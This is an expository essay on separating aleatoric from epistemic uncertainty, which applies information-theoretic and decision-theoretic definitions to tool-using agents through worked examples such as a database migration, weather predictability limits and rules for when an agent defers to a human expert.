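Young also derives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces the epistemic term. Averaged over the possible results, the reduction is

I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

with everything conditional on the data already collected. The positive term is what the observation would teach the learner about J. The subtracted term, which Young describes as redundancy, is what the observation would still teach about J to somebody who already knew the outcome Y. The formula follows from writing the information that Y and Z jointly carry about J in two ways, once with Z first and once with Y first.

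The loaded coin illustrates the formula. One practice toss gives 0.53 bits of information about which side the coin favours. It would still give 0.21 bits to somebody who already knew how the next toss would land. The difference, 0.32 bits, equals the average fall in epistemic uncertainty, from 0.53 to 0.21 bits.

An observation can thus tell the learner a lot about J without helping it predict the next toss. Suppose J records both the coin's favoured side and the year it was minted. Reading the year teaches the learner a lot about J, but it would teach someone who already knew the next toss just as much, so the two terms cancel. BALD, a widely used score for choosing training examples, ranks them by how much they reveal about the model's parameters and leaves out the subtraction.

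The difference can be negative. When the training data carry no information about J, the positive term is zero, so more such data never reduce the epistemic term and may increase it. Young simulated a learner that had to extrapolate a curve. The curve came from one of two families, and the latent variable J indicated which. The families behaved identically between −3 and 3, where all the training points lay, but varied by different amounts outside that range. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term for a prediction at 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The rise was small, but it appeared at every step in ten repeated runs.

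This gives a test. If the epistemic term falls significantly as ordinary data accumulate, the data must contain information about J. The test behaved correctly in 20 trials, ten where the data could distinguish the candidates and ten where they could not. If the term does not fall, the test is inconclusive, because learning may just be slow. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic term. Young argues that the usual method, which measures disagreement among separately trained networks, does not supply one.

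A sensor can also create epistemic uncertainty where there was none. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and covers each with a cup. J is the coin under the left cup, and Y, the outcome to predict, is the coin under the right cup. Learning J doesn't help predict Y, so the epistemic term is zero and the whole bit of uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. Now a sensor reports whether the coins match. The reading alone doesn't help predict Y either, but anyone who has it and then looks under the left cup knows both coins. The uncertainty is still one bit, but all of it is now epistemic. The formula for the reduction in epistemic uncertainty gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit, which means that epistemic uncertainty rose by one bit.

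This result makes sense if the epistemic term measures how much learning J would help, because reading the sensor has made J useful. It would be strange if the term measured ignorance, since the learner knows more after reading the sensor.

### The reply that reducible means reducible in principle

An obvious objection is that the definition was not meant so literally. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle", though they also ask what "reducible" means and call the notion "somewhat blurry upon closer inspection". On this reading, uncertainty about the coin in the drawer is epistemic because some possible observation would remove it, whatever type of observation that is.

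Young has a logical reply and a practical one. The logical reply is that the objection gives up the definition that the theorem attacks, since "reducible by some data" already refers to a wider acquisition class than more training data. If the class is unlimited, the definition merely repeats the measure. The practical reply is that systems use the literal definition whatever their designers say. For example, the active-learning loops described earlier collect more data of the usual kind, and researchers test a new estimator by checking that its epistemic estimate shrinks as the dataset grows. At least one well-known estimator has this shrinkage built into its formula.

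The practical reply seems right about such systems, and it also limits what the theorem establishes. A researcher who means "in principle", without relying on the literal version, does not contradict herself. But she still needs to say which observations count, because if all of them did, she could wait until the coin had landed and no uncertainty would be aleatoric. Young's set-up avoids this by assuming that, once J is known, the data give the learner no further information about the outcome.

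Young credits Baan and colleagues, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman with noticing earlier that the definition mixes two ideas. The proof adds a case in which the two standard criteria give opposite labels even though the model, the latent variable and the data are all fixed. The seven schools' dispute over the trick coin had the same structure, but those researchers had chosen rival measures, whereas in Young's case a single researcher might hold both views at once.

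*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty about a network's weights can remain even with unlimited data. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Three different hidden units can be arranged in six ways that all make identical predictions, so no data can distinguish the arrangements. A network with more units than it needs can also divide one unit's work among several in infinitely many proportions. Uncertainty about the weights therefore persists after uncertainty about the predictions has disappeared. This is nearly the reverse of the drawer example, where the prediction itself stays uncertain. The remaining uncertainty is harmless to somebody who only needs the predictions, but a measure based on how much the weights vary would still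 count it as epistemic.

### The aleatoric part depends on the latent variable

Young defines the epistemic part relative to an acquisition class, but the aleatoric part as whatever uncertainty remains after learning J. As with the library question, the size of the aleatoric part depends on what the modeller includes in J.

The model that Depeweg and colleagues use shows this especially clearly because it has two unobserved quantities: the network's weights, which are the same for every case, and a variable z, which has a separate value for each case and stands for unrecorded features that affect the outcome. They condition on the weights alone, so uncertainty from the weights counts as epistemic and uncertainty from z counts as aleatoric. In one of their test problems, the outcome follows 10 sin(x) half the time and 10 cos(x) the other half, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. At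 x = 0 the outcome is therefore near 0 or near 10. Knowing which curve applies would reduce uncertainty about the outcome by almost exactly one bit, which their split counts as aleatoric. If a modeller included the choice of curve in J, the same bit would become epistemic.

The choice of J also explains the odd rise in the epistemic term in Young's simulation. Extra information cannot raise the total entropy on average, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic term rose. In that simulation J contained only the family of curves, so doubt about which particular curve was true counted as aleatoric, even though ordinary training points reduced it.

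Hoarau and colleagues prove the general relation for added measurements. If x is what a system already knows about a case and x′ is a further measurement, then

H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, x′) = I(Y; x′ | x)

The new measurement reduces the uncertainty by exactly the information it adds about the outcome beyond what the old ones gave. Since mutual information is never negative, the new measurement cannot raise the uncertainty on average. They describe this as shrinking "the irreducible part of uncertainty", which makes sense only if "irreducible" means irreducible with the measurements already in use.

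How much a measurement helps depends on the question. In hospital records covering eight diseases, their model found none of the E. coli infections from basic data such as age, weight and blood pressure, 2% after adding laboratory tests, and 40% after adding cultures. For alcoholic cirrhosis the figures were 1%, 59% and 62%, so the cultures added little. For hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) the rate fell from 77% to 66% with laboratory tests, then rose to 67% with cultures. The proof still holds because it concerns the true probabilities averaged over cases, whereas a trained model must learn to use the extra measurements and can misuse them.

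### Starting from the decision

Reducibility can be defined without J. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues start with a decision and a loss function, which specifies how bad each action would be under each possible truth. A decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss under her current beliefs. They define her uncertainty as that lowest expected loss.

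Variance and entropy are special cases. If an agent has to name a number and the loss is the squared error, its uncertainty is the variance of its beliefs. If it has to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, its uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs. Agents that face different decisions should therefore measure uncertainty differently, even if they have the same beliefs.

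Reducibility then means an expected fall in this quantity. Let h_n be the uncertainty after n observations, and let a policy π determine how the next m are collected. The reducible amount is

h_n − E[h_{n+m}]

where the average runs over the data that π might actually produce. A particular batch of data can increase the uncertainty, as an unexpected tail does for the loaded coin. Letting m grow without limit gives a split into a reducible and an irreducible part. The loss function, the learning method and the data-collection policy together determine the split.

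Suppose someone must guess how the loaded coin will land and pays one euro if she is wrong. With no practice tosses, her expected loss is 50 cents. One practice toss lowers it to 18 cents. A second leaves it at 18 cents, because if it agrees with the first she keeps her guess, and if it disagrees she again has no reason to prefer either side. A third lowers it to about 12 cents, and unlimited tosses lower it to 10. The second toss reduces the entropy, however, from about 0.68 to 0.59 bits. So after the first toss, some of her uncertainty is reducible by one more toss if she must state a probability and is scored by logarithmic loss, but none of it is if she only has to guess.

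Bickford Smith and colleagues note that if a learner has a correct Bayesian model, updates it exactly and samples densely from the whole range of inputs, it should end with the same beliefs whatever policy it used to choose its samples. They add that if there is any error in the model or the updating, the final beliefs do depend on the policy. The drawer example shows why dense sampling is needed, since its learner has a correct model and updates it exactly but never samples the input that matters.

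They also advise against putting much weight on the limit of unlimited data, which nobody has. The expected fall in uncertainty from a feasible amount of new data is more useful for deciding what to collect. The learner can only estimate this fall, because it must predict the new data with its own model, and a model trained on little data predicts poorly. For the same reason, they treat the usual mutual-information term as an estimate, often a poor one, of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. In simple simulations where they could calculate the true value, the estimate was far off when the learner had few observations.

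Under both Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition and Young's, a statement about reducibility is incomplete until somebody specifies the source of new data. The two definitions give different results for the two covered coins. Under Young's, the match sensor creates one bit of epistemic uncertainty. Under Bickford Smith and colleagues', the uncertainty for somebody predicting the right-hand coin is one bit both before and after the sensor reading. Their definition is easier to use when the modeller has no good reason to single out one latent variable, which is usually the case for an agent's designer.

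### From training data to an agent's tools

Young proves these results for a learner and its data. Applying them to an agent with tools is a further inference, but the definitions allow it. An acquisition plan can be any adaptive policy, including a sequence of searches, lookups and questions, and the formula for the value of an observation holds whatever the observation's source.

Suppose a language model with tools is working as a travel agent and must tell a wheelchair user whether a small hotel has a step at its entrance. It can read guest reviews. If guests are equally unlikely to mention the entrance whether or not there is a step, the reviews correspond to the table coin. The agent can read hundreds of them and learn nothing about the step, while one message to the hotel would settle the question. If the agent can message the hotel, it should, but a rule that tells it to keep searching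 while its uncertainty is epistemic will keep it reading reviews, and a rule that treats failed searches as a sign of inherent risk will make it hand the question to a person.

The analogy fails in one respect, because Young assumes that data bear on the outcome only through J, which is reasonable for past examples but not for tools. The booking agent that already knows how often passengers miss the 35-minute connection has no latent variable left to learn, so its remaining uncertainty, a 10% risk of a missed connection, is aleatoric by Young's definition. Checking on the incoming plane still reduces that uncertainty, because it gives information about this particular flight. For an agent, then, the aleatoric part must also be defined relative to an acquisition class, not only the epistemic part.

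The natural repair is to apply the class to the total. An agent's residual uncertainty is the lowest expected entropy of the outcome that any plan in a stated class can reach within a stated budget:

R = inf E[H(Y | D, Z₁, …, Z_k)]

If the class consists of a fixed set of experiments, this is what Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call effective aleatoric uncertainty. A designer can replace the entropy with the expected loss from the decision at hand, as Bickford Smith and colleagues would. The formula contains no latent variable, so nobody has to decide whether the choice between two curves belongs to the model or to chance. But the designer must state the tools and the budget, and finding the best plan may take more computation than the agent has available.

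The formula ranges over whole plans because observations that are useless separately can be informative together. In the covered-coins example, neither the match sensor nor a look under the left cup helps an agent predict the right-hand coin on its own, but using both removes the full bit of uncertainty. A designer who tested each tool separately would conclude that the coin was a matter of chance.

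## How time, computation and intervention change what counts as inherent risk

If a designer specifies an agent's options and budget, she can work out how much inherent outcome risk remains, meaning the uncertainty that no permitted plan could remove. She can then check whether it changes when the agent gets another tool or another hour.

Suppose an agent has to run a database migration that moves a company's customer records into a new layout. There is a 25% chance that the records contain a hidden conflict with the new layout, in which case the migration will fail. If there is no conflict, there is still a 4% chance that a network drop will make it fail. The total chance of failure is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 28%, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.86 bits.

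The agent can test the migration on a copy of the database, which takes 40 minutes and reveals any conflict. If the test finds one, failure is certain and the entropy is zero. If it doesn't, a 4% chance of failure remains, with an entropy of 0.24 bits. The test finds no conflict three quarters of the time, so the entropy after it is 0.18 bits on average. An agent with an hour to spare can therefore expect to reduce its uncertainty from 0.86 bits to 0.18, but an agent with ten minutes can't finish the test, so all 0.86 bits are irreducible for it.

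Suppose the agent can also scan the database's error log, which takes five minutes. The scan gives a warning for three quarters of databases with a conflict and for one quarter of those without.

| Time available | Residual uncertainty with the copy test only | With the copy test and the log scan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.86 bits | 0.73 bits |
| 1 hour | 0.18 bits | 0.18 bits |

As with Young's measure of irreducible epistemic uncertainty, more time or another tool can never raise these numbers. This holds only on average, and a single result can still increase uncertainty. For example, a warning from the log scan raises the chance of a conflict from 25% to 50%, which raises the entropy to almost exactly one bit.

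With the conflict as the latent variable, the usual formula gives 0.67 bits of epistemic and 0.18 bits of aleatoric uncertainty whether the agent has ten minutes or a year. But an agent with ten minutes and only the copy test cannot reduce the epistemic part. Its instruction is clear and it knows everything it could have learned in time, so the whole 28% fits the definition of inherent outcome risk. If the agent had started an hour earlier, only the network drop would have counted as inherent, although the database and the network would have been the same.

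### Facts the agent has not had time to work out

The formula for residual uncertainty ignores the time it takes to compute an answer. Suppose the possible conflict is that two customers have the same ID number, and the agent already holds the complete table of a million records. In standard probability theory, the chance of a conflict is then already 0 or 1 because the answer follows from the agent's data, but in practice the agent doesn't know which until it checks. Comparing every record with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons, or just over 40 minutes at 200 million a second. Sorting the records by ID puts any duplicates next to each other and takes about 20 million comparisons, a fraction of a second.

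Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows everything its evidence implies. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), looked for a theory of probability without it. He considers someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the standard theory fully, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than she could win. Roughly, Hacking proposes spreading probability over everything she has not yet ruled out, including possibilities that a longer calculation would show to be impossible. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities dynamic if they can change through calculation alone, as a chess player's confidence in a position does while she analyses it.

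*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a precise standard for such probabilities. It describes a market with a share for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, where each share pays one dollar if its statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Very roughly, the reasoner meets the standard if no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and limits her possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

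*Logical Induction* (2016) gives an algorithm that meets this standard. It learns patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the statements. Where the truth looks random, it learns suitable statistics. For example, if no fast method can predict remote digits of π better than chance, the algorithm comes to give each of them a 10% chance of being a 7. The standard limits profits over unlimited time, so it guarantees little about how good the price of one statement is today, which is what an agent with ten minutes needs to know.

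A designer can repair the definition of residual uncertainty by including calculations in the agent's plans and computing time in its budget. With the same table, machine and ten-minute budget, the residual uncertainty is then 0.86 bits if the agent can only compare pairs and 0.18 bits if it can sort.

Some calculations would take too long for any agent to finish. Suppose the records arrive encrypted and the company has lost the 128-bit key. The agent can check any guess against the records, so the information it already has determines the answer. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Although chance plays no part in this uncertainty, nobody can remove it unless somebody finds a flaw in the cipher.

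### Waiting for the event

Uncertainty about an event also ends when the event happens. Once the migration is over, the agent knows whether the network dropped, but it can no longer choose a different evening. Waiting helps only if the information arrives before the agent has to decide.

Suppose all network drops come from thunderstorms. A storm is near the cable one evening in ten, and a migration on a stormy evening has a 40% chance of a drop. Three weeks ahead, the agent can't tell which evenings will be stormy, so its risk is 4%, with an entropy of 0.24 bits. On the evening itself, weather radar shows whether a storm is near. The risk is then either zero or 40%, and the entropy averages about 0.10 bits. If the agent can also postpone the job until a clear evening, it can avoid the risk altogether.

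Waiting can hurt when the situation keeps changing. If customers keep adding records, a test on an hour-old copy can't reveal conflicts that arose in the past hour. Extra time still can't raise the residual uncertainty as defined, because the agent can act early, but this guarantee doesn't cover an agent that must wait for a fixed slot.

### Making a failure harmless without predicting it

Databases can carry out a group of changes as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the network drops halfway through, the database rolls back to its old state and the agent can try again. The agent can't predict the network any better than before, and each attempt still has 0.24 bits of uncertainty. But if drops are independent, allowing one retry reduces the risk of failure, which looked inherent, from 4% to 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%.

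If the drops come from storms and the agent retries at once, both attempts share a cause, like the two cables from one batch. The chance of two drops is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6%, ten times what it would be if the drops were independent. A hidden conflict makes every attempt fail, so retrying doesn't help.

The agent does learn something from a failed attempt, though. If drops are independent, one failure raises the chance of a conflict from 25% to 89%, and a second raises it to 99.5%. If the migration takes four minutes, an agent with ten minutes to spare can find out about the conflict by trying twice, whereas the 40-minute test would take too long. Without the rollback, this would have been a reckless way to gather information. An intervention can therefore reduce the harm from a failure and also let the agent safely make observations that it otherwise could not.

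Entropy is a poor measure of an agent's success when the agent can change the outcome. Suppose it has an hour to run the copy test and repair any conflict it finds before migrating. The chance of failure is then 4% whether or not there was a conflict, which gives an entropy of 0.24 bits. If it ran the test but repaired nothing, the average entropy would be only 0.18 bits, because it would sometimes be certain of failure. Repairing conflicts therefore cuts the average risk from 28% to 4% but slightly raises the average entropy. An agent that only minimised entropy might even delete the database, because the migration would then be certain to fail and the entropy would be zero.

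A designer whose agent can intervene should therefore use expected loss, as Bickford Smith and colleagues do, or at least the chance of the bad outcome. For the migration, the lowest achievable chance of failure is 28% with ten minutes and the copy test, 4% with an hour to test and repair, and 0.16% if the agent can also roll back and retry once after an independent drop. The designer also has to specify the outcome. A rollback protects the records, but it can't recall an email the migration has already sent to customers, and it may not be enough if the new layout has to be live by nine o'clock.

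### The determinist's objection

A determinist would say that none of these risks was ever inherent, because coins, dice, storms and electrical noise obey laws under which the present state fixes the future. Someone who knew that state exactly, like Laplace's demon, could calculate the result. On this view, a person who calls an uncertainty irreducible has mistaken the limits of her model for a feature of the world.

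The determinist has a point about many things that people treat as random. Technicians at Harvard built a spring-driven machine for the statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues that tosses a coin so regularly that it always lands the same way up. Software is an even clearer case. Suppose a company's network uses a pseudorandom number generator to send each job down one of 25 lines, one of which is faulty. In the records, this looks like a 4% risk due to pure chance. But the generator is deterministic, so an agent that can read its current state can work out which line comes next.

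The argument doesn't help an agent that lacks the demon's abilities. In ordinary air, a tiny error in a molecule's direction grows roughly 200-fold at each collision. An error of one part in 10³⁰ would make the prediction useless after about 13 collisions, or around two billionths of a second. No instrument measures anything to thirty decimal places, so nobody will ever forecast thermal noise from the movements of individual particles. An agent whose acquisition class included the demon's measurements couldn't exist. A determinist can accept all this, because it may be that all uncertainty is ignorance and that nobody can ever remove some of it.

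Quantum events are better candidates for chance in the world itself. According to standard quantum theory, no measurement shows in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, so if an atom has a half-life of an hour, an agent has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will decay in the next hour. Physicists disagree about whether the basic laws involve chance. In Bohmian mechanics particles follow definite paths, and in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens in some branch of reality, so neither has chance in its basic laws. But both give an observer the same probabilities as the standard theory, so the agent's uncertainty is one bit whichever interpretation is right.

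Interventions can also remove risk that comes from quantum events. A photon polarised at 45 degrees to a filter passes through half the time, and nobody can predict whether it will. But an agent that can turn the filter to match the photon's polarisation can make it pass every time. Similarly, nobody can foresee a cosmic ray flipping a single bit in a router's memory and taking down the network, but error-correcting memory would repair the bit and let the migration continue.

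### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Some large systems follow known laws but are extremely sensitive to small differences in their initial conditions. The atmosphere is the most studied example. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) describes a long-standing paradigm under which its state is "inherently unpredictable beyond roughly two weeks". If that is right, no amount of measurement and computation can remove all uncertainty about next month's weather.

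*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure for how far ahead the weather can be predicted to 1966, when Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. The later estimates it reviews range from about 15 to 23 days, depending on the region and the method.

Sensitivity to small errors doesn't by itself limit how far ahead we can forecast. If errors doubled every day whatever their size, each halving of the errors in today's measurements would extend a useful forecast by another day, without end. In 1969, however, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere, errors at the smallest scales grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. Suppose the first halving then adds one day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on. Better measurements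 could never extend the forecast by more than two days in total. Researchers call this stronger phenomenon the butterfly effect, though popular accounts often use the name for any sensitivity to small errors.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for such a limit in ICON, a conventional model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. They ran groups of five forecasts whose starting conditions differed by amounts ranging from today's full measurement uncertainty down to a thousandth of it, and timed how long each group took to reach a quarter of the maximum spread. This time lengthened steadily as the differences shrank to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, then more slowly, and levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All the forecasts started from a single date in June 2021. Selz and Craig note that the threshold of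 a quarter is arbitrary and reflects how much uncertainty a particular user will tolerate. A more tolerant user would have a later limit.

In the same experiment, several machine-learning weather models showed no levelling off, as if better measurements could extend forecasts for ever. Others levelled off, in the clearest cases at 15 to 17 days, but Selz and Craig traced this to numerical noise, which vanished in two of the models when they ran those two on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

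Vonich and Hakim took the opposite approach and asked whether good long forecasts exist at all. They ran the machine-learning model GraphCast from the recorded conditions at a given moment, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used a more precise calculation and a longer period. Those forecasts remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

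These forecasts relied on hindsight. Vonich and Hakim present the result as a proof that such starting conditions exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open question. Adding the average adjustment to every starting point, without tailoring it to the weather that followed, reduced the error by only 1–2% over 30 days. When they fed the adjusted conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. This suggests that part of each adjustment corrected GraphCast's own faults rather than errors in the measurements.

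Hindsight could in principle explain the whole result, because a flexible enough search can make a model reproduce almost anything. The starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather they had to reproduce, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since large-scale weather varies smoothly and may need far fewer numbers to describe it. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is predictable for at least a month at large scales, and that small errors may affect the larger patterns only weakly. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view but trust the conventional models more on this subject.

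*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the machine-learning models lack the limit. Their training data consist of snapshots hours apart on a coarse grid, which leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. In a test on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well, and errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the full system. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with a one-hour step did so for only 2.0.

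The absence of a predictability limit in these models is therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere has none. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that the networks can run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, which should be practically impossible for the real atmosphere. They add that disagreeing with a conventional model does not prove a machine-learning model wrong, because conventional models have known faults too. A trained model can also use extra information badly, as with the laboratory tests in the hospital records, so the worse forecasts from more detailed data do not show that the extra information raised the residual uncertainty.

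An older calculation, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Neural networks now do it with about 40 years of data. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, and nobody had yet found the better method. Any claim that no realistic amount of resources would be enough can fail in the same way, because someone may find a better method.

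Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted are still changing. *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) reports on a model that could triple the usual two weeks. *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* (Adrien, 2026) describes a study that puts the theoretical limit at about 129 days. That figure is compatible with the 12 to 13 days from ICON because it estimates how long the atmosphere could keep any trace of its starting state, and a trace may be much too faint to be useful for planning.

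The dispute matters less to the migration agent than when it must decide. No forecast available today can predict whether a thunderstorm will pass over a particular cable on a particular evening a month from now. If the agent can choose the evening a day ahead, the limit doesn't affect it, because every plausible estimate of the limit is much longer than a day.

### Other people's choices

Now suppose the network drops because a technician restarts the router, which she does on 4% of evenings. The agent can ask her. If she has already planned a restart, her answer resolves the uncertainty. If she hasn't decided, there may be no fact yet to discover, and this uncertainty is arguably more inherent than that of a coin toss. But asking may prompt her to decide, and she can promise to leave the router alone until the migration is over. Asking a person a question can therefore be both an observation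 and an intervention.

An attacker who wants to disrupt the migration is harder to deal with. If the agent learns to predict attacks from past ones, the attacker has a reason to change the pattern or choose the time at random. Studying more past attacks may then help the agent very little, because the attacker deliberately stays hard to predict. Keeping its schedule secret may help the agent more.

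The agent can't ask a million customers whether they will log on this evening, and it can't predict what any one of them will do. But if they decide independently, it can forecast quite accurately how many will log on, and that number determines whether the network becomes overloaded. A shared influence, such as a football final, would make the forecast unreliable.

### Risks that remain on every realistic budget

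A designer can test whether a risk is inherent by comparing how much of it remains at the smallest and largest budgets her agent might realistically have. By this test, the risk from the hidden conflict is not inherent, because it is 25% when the agent has ten minutes and zero after an hour of testing and repair. The risk from the pseudorandom choice of line is not inherent either if the agent can read the generator's state, and the same is true of the technician's plans if the agent can ask her and she knows them.

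Some uncertainties count as inherent because the agent cannot reduce them. If a cosmic ray causes the network drop, the 4% stays the same whether the agent has ten minutes or ten years to take measurements. Thermal noise and the lost encryption key also count, although thermal noise may be entirely deterministic and the key certainly involves no chance. A thunderstorm on a particular evening a month ahead counts at present, but that could change as forecasts improve.

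Even in these cases, the agent may be able to reduce the risk by acting, though not by observing more. An agent with error-correcting memory doesn't need to predict cosmic rays, and an agent that can roll back and retry once can cut a 4% risk to 0.16%. The risk stays the same on every realistic budget only if the agent must commit before the event and can neither influence the event nor protect itself from the result. An agent that bets on a quantum random-number generator and can't withdraw the bet is in that position. An agent that runs migrations or books flights is in that position only if its designer or a deadline has removed its other options.

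## What the analysis of decisions says about deferral by type of uncertainty

An agent that can't remove a risk must still choose between going ahead and handing the decision to someone else. Common advice bases the agent's response on the type of uncertainty. The agent should ask the user if the request is ambiguous, look things up if it lacks knowledge, and hand over the decision if the risk is inherent. Decision theorists instead compare the expected loss of each available action.

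*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a system that follows the advice about asking and looking things up. At each step, a language model proposes several interpretations of what the user wants, without seeing its other proposals, and predicts the agent's next action under each. If the predictions differ between interpretations, the system calls the uncertainty aleatoric and asks the user. If the next action is uncertain even under a fixed interpretation, it calls the uncertainty epistemic and checks a fact with a tool. It clarifies the user's goal before checking any facts, because what it needs to look up may depend on that goal. If both uncertainties are below their thresholds, the agent acts.

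The system uses "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that asking the user would remove, as does Hou and colleagues' method for detecting ambiguous questions. The label causes no problem here, because the system responds according to whether the missing information is with the user or in the world. It has no category for inherent risk. Lin and colleagues instead link deferral to missing knowledge, so people who sort uncertainty by type disagree about which type should lead to deferral.

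### Prices for the migration

The database migration shows how the two approaches compare. There is a 25% chance of a hidden conflict that makes the migration fail. If there is no conflict, there is a 4% chance that a network drop makes it fail. Suppose a failure costs 100, the test on a copy costs 2, an engineer's inspection costs 5 and repairing a known conflict costs 8. The engineer can find and repair any conflict within ten minutes, but she can't predict a network drop. For now, assume that nobody can postpone the job or undo a failure.

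Running the migration at once has an expected cost of 28. Testing first has an expected cost of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which covers the test, a one-in-four chance of a repair costing 8, and the remaining 4% network risk. Calling the engineer has an expected cost of 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, so an agent with an hour should run the test.

With only ten minutes, the agent can't run the test, and calling the engineer is much better than going ahead. The type-based rule leads to that choice only if the designer classifies the conflict as inherent because the agent has no time to find it. If she uses the entropy formula, the conflict counts as missing knowledge, and the rule has the agent search for information it can't get in time.

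Suppose the agent had the hour and the test found no conflict. Only the network risk remains, and nothing the agent could look up would reduce it. If any risk in the example is inherent, this one is, so under the rule the agent hands over the decision. But running costs 4 and calling the engineer costs 9, because she can't foresee the drop either. Even an engineer who could guarantee that the network stayed up would save only 4, which is less than her inspection costs.

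### From a fixed threshold to a comparison with the expert

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and declining has a fixed loss λ, which is less than one half. As Lin and colleagues set it out, the best policy is to answer only if the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1 − λ. This threshold depends only on the losses, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

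For the migration, one could treat handing over as a fixed cost of 11 against a failure cost of 100, so that λ is 0.11. Under Chow's rule, the agent would then run the migration if the chance of failure were below 11%. This gives the right answer with ten minutes, when the risk is 28%, and after a clean test, when it is 4%. But if the records have passed the test and the network drops 28% of the time, the agent would again call the engineer. She would cost 5 and leave the 28% risk unchanged, so the expected total would be 33 instead of the 28 from running the migration without her.

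The rule fails here because it charges the same price for every handover, whether or not the person can help. Work on learning to defer, which began around 2018, replaces that fixed price with the expert's own expected loss. If c is the cost of asking, the system should defer on a case x when

E[loss of the agent | x] > E[loss of the expert | x] + c

With ten minutes, the engineer's expected loss is 6, made up of 2 for repairs and 4 for the network. Deferring adds 5, for a total of 11, which is less than the expected loss of 28 from acting without the engineer, so deferring is better. After a clean test, acting has an expected loss of 4 and deferring has 9. On the bad network, acting has 28 and deferring has 33, so acting is better in both cases. The comparison gives the action with the lowest expected loss each time.

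A system must learn both sides of this inequality from examples. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that common training methods based on confidence can fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data. They instead treated "defer" as one more answer the system could give, and trained it with an objective that does lead to the best policy.

The engineer may also be worth calling when she knows no more than the agent. Suppose that on the bad network she can switch the migration to a backup line that drops only 1% of the time. The expected loss from calling her is then 5 + 1 = 6, although nobody has learned anything about the main line.

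| Situation | Run now | Test first | Call the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, records untested | 28 | No time | **11** |
| An hour, records untested | 28 | **8** | 11 |
| Records tested and clean | **4** | Already done | 9 |
| Records clean, network drops 28% of the time | **28** | Already done | 33 |
| The same, but the engineer has a backup line | 28 | Already done | **6** |

The cheapest action in each row is in bold. Whether to call the engineer depends on whether she has information or options that the agent lacks, and whether these are worth the interruption. The type of uncertainty is at best a clue. Another person might have the knowledge the agent is missing, whereas nobody knows in advance when a network will drop. Even then, a person may be able to help, as the backup line shows.

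### What an observation is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out how to calculate the value of information, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker makes an observation first. With a free test, the migration would cost 6 on average. The test is worth 22 to an agent that could otherwise only run the migration for 28, but only 5 to an agent that could call the engineer for 11. Either agent should pay 2 for the test, but an agent with a cheaper alternative has less reason to.

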